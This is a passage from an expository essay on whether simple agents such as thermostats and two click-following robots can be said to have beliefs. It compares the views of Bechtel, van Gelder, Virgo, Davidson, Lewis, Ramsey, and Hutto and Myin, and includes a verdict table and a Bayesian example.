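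William Bechtel replied to van Gelder that the arms do stand in for the engine's speed, because the speed affects the valve only through the arm angle. A broader reply is that coupling can explain only behaviour directed at things the agent is in contact with. Baker, Lange and colleagues discuss "representation-hungry" abilities, which involve things that are distant, abstract or nonexistent, such as planning a route through a maze the animal has never entered. These abilities are hard to explain without internal states that stand in for what is missing. The click robot is a borderline case because it has to remember past clicks but never has to imagine any.

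Virgo and colleagues suggest that the two camps need not disagree, because models and dynamical coupling "appear to be two sides of the same coin". This is almost literally true for a regulating set. The thermostat's belief map is its regulating set sorted by heater state, so anyone with either description can write down the other.

An anti-representationalist can accept this and conclude that the belief map is redundant, because it predicts nothing that the coupling doesn't. Virgo and colleagues partly agree, writing that their models arise from the dynamics and do not explain them. They also see a link to enactivism, which holds that meaning comes from an organism's need to keep itself alive. Their theorem implies that an organism that successfully regulates its own body can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings. Enactivists might also limit the observer's choice of goal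 by giving priority to the organism's survival.

But the two descriptions match only while the attributed model is the environment the agent is coupled to. If someone puts headphones on the click robot and plays random clicks, an observer can still consistently attribute to it a belief about a single source, even though there is no source for the robot to be coupled to. The coupling description also applies when the attributed beliefs are false, as when the thermostat warms a room that has fallen to 10 °C.

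### Two robots and several verdicts

None of these philosophers discussed the click robots, but their views imply different verdicts.

| View | Counting robot | List-storing robot |
|---|---|---|
| The observer chooses | Many consistent readings | All of those readings and many more |
| Beliefs are real patterns | As much of a believer as its turns make it | Exactly the same |
| Davidson | No beliefs, because he thought belief requires language | The same |
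| Lewis | Whatever best fits its turns and its counter | Whatever best fits its turns and its list |
| William Ramsey | At most a small model of the lead | Perhaps a record of past clicks, and a brief tally at each turn |
| Van Gelder | Probably just a state coupled to the clicks | More like the digital governor, with stored records and separate steps |
| Hutto and Myin | No content | No content |

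The result in the first row holds even though the robots behave identically, because an observer who can see the list has a separate state for every series of clicks and can assign each state whatever belief Bayes' rule requires. The observer can even use the model that failed for the counter, in which the source swaps sides with probability 1/10 after each click. Under that model, the robot would be 45% confident that the source is on the right after "right, left" and 55% confident after "left, right".

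If the robot wanted to face the source, it would turn right when it was 55% confident, but it turns left after both series. Requiring its actions to fit its beliefs therefore rules out this reading. An observer could keep the reading only by saying that the robot has a belief it never acts on, which is the kind of representation that Ramsey rejects and the survey's third level excludes.

Whether such hidden differences matter can depend on the task. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, considers two agents waiting for a moving object. One estimates the object's distance and speed, and the other estimates how long it will take to arrive. An error that delays both estimates equally does no harm if the agents only have to act at the same moment, but it does if they have to meet the object. Similarly, the two click robots are interchangeable in any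 task that depends only on which side is ahead, but only the list-storing one could report which side the third click came from.
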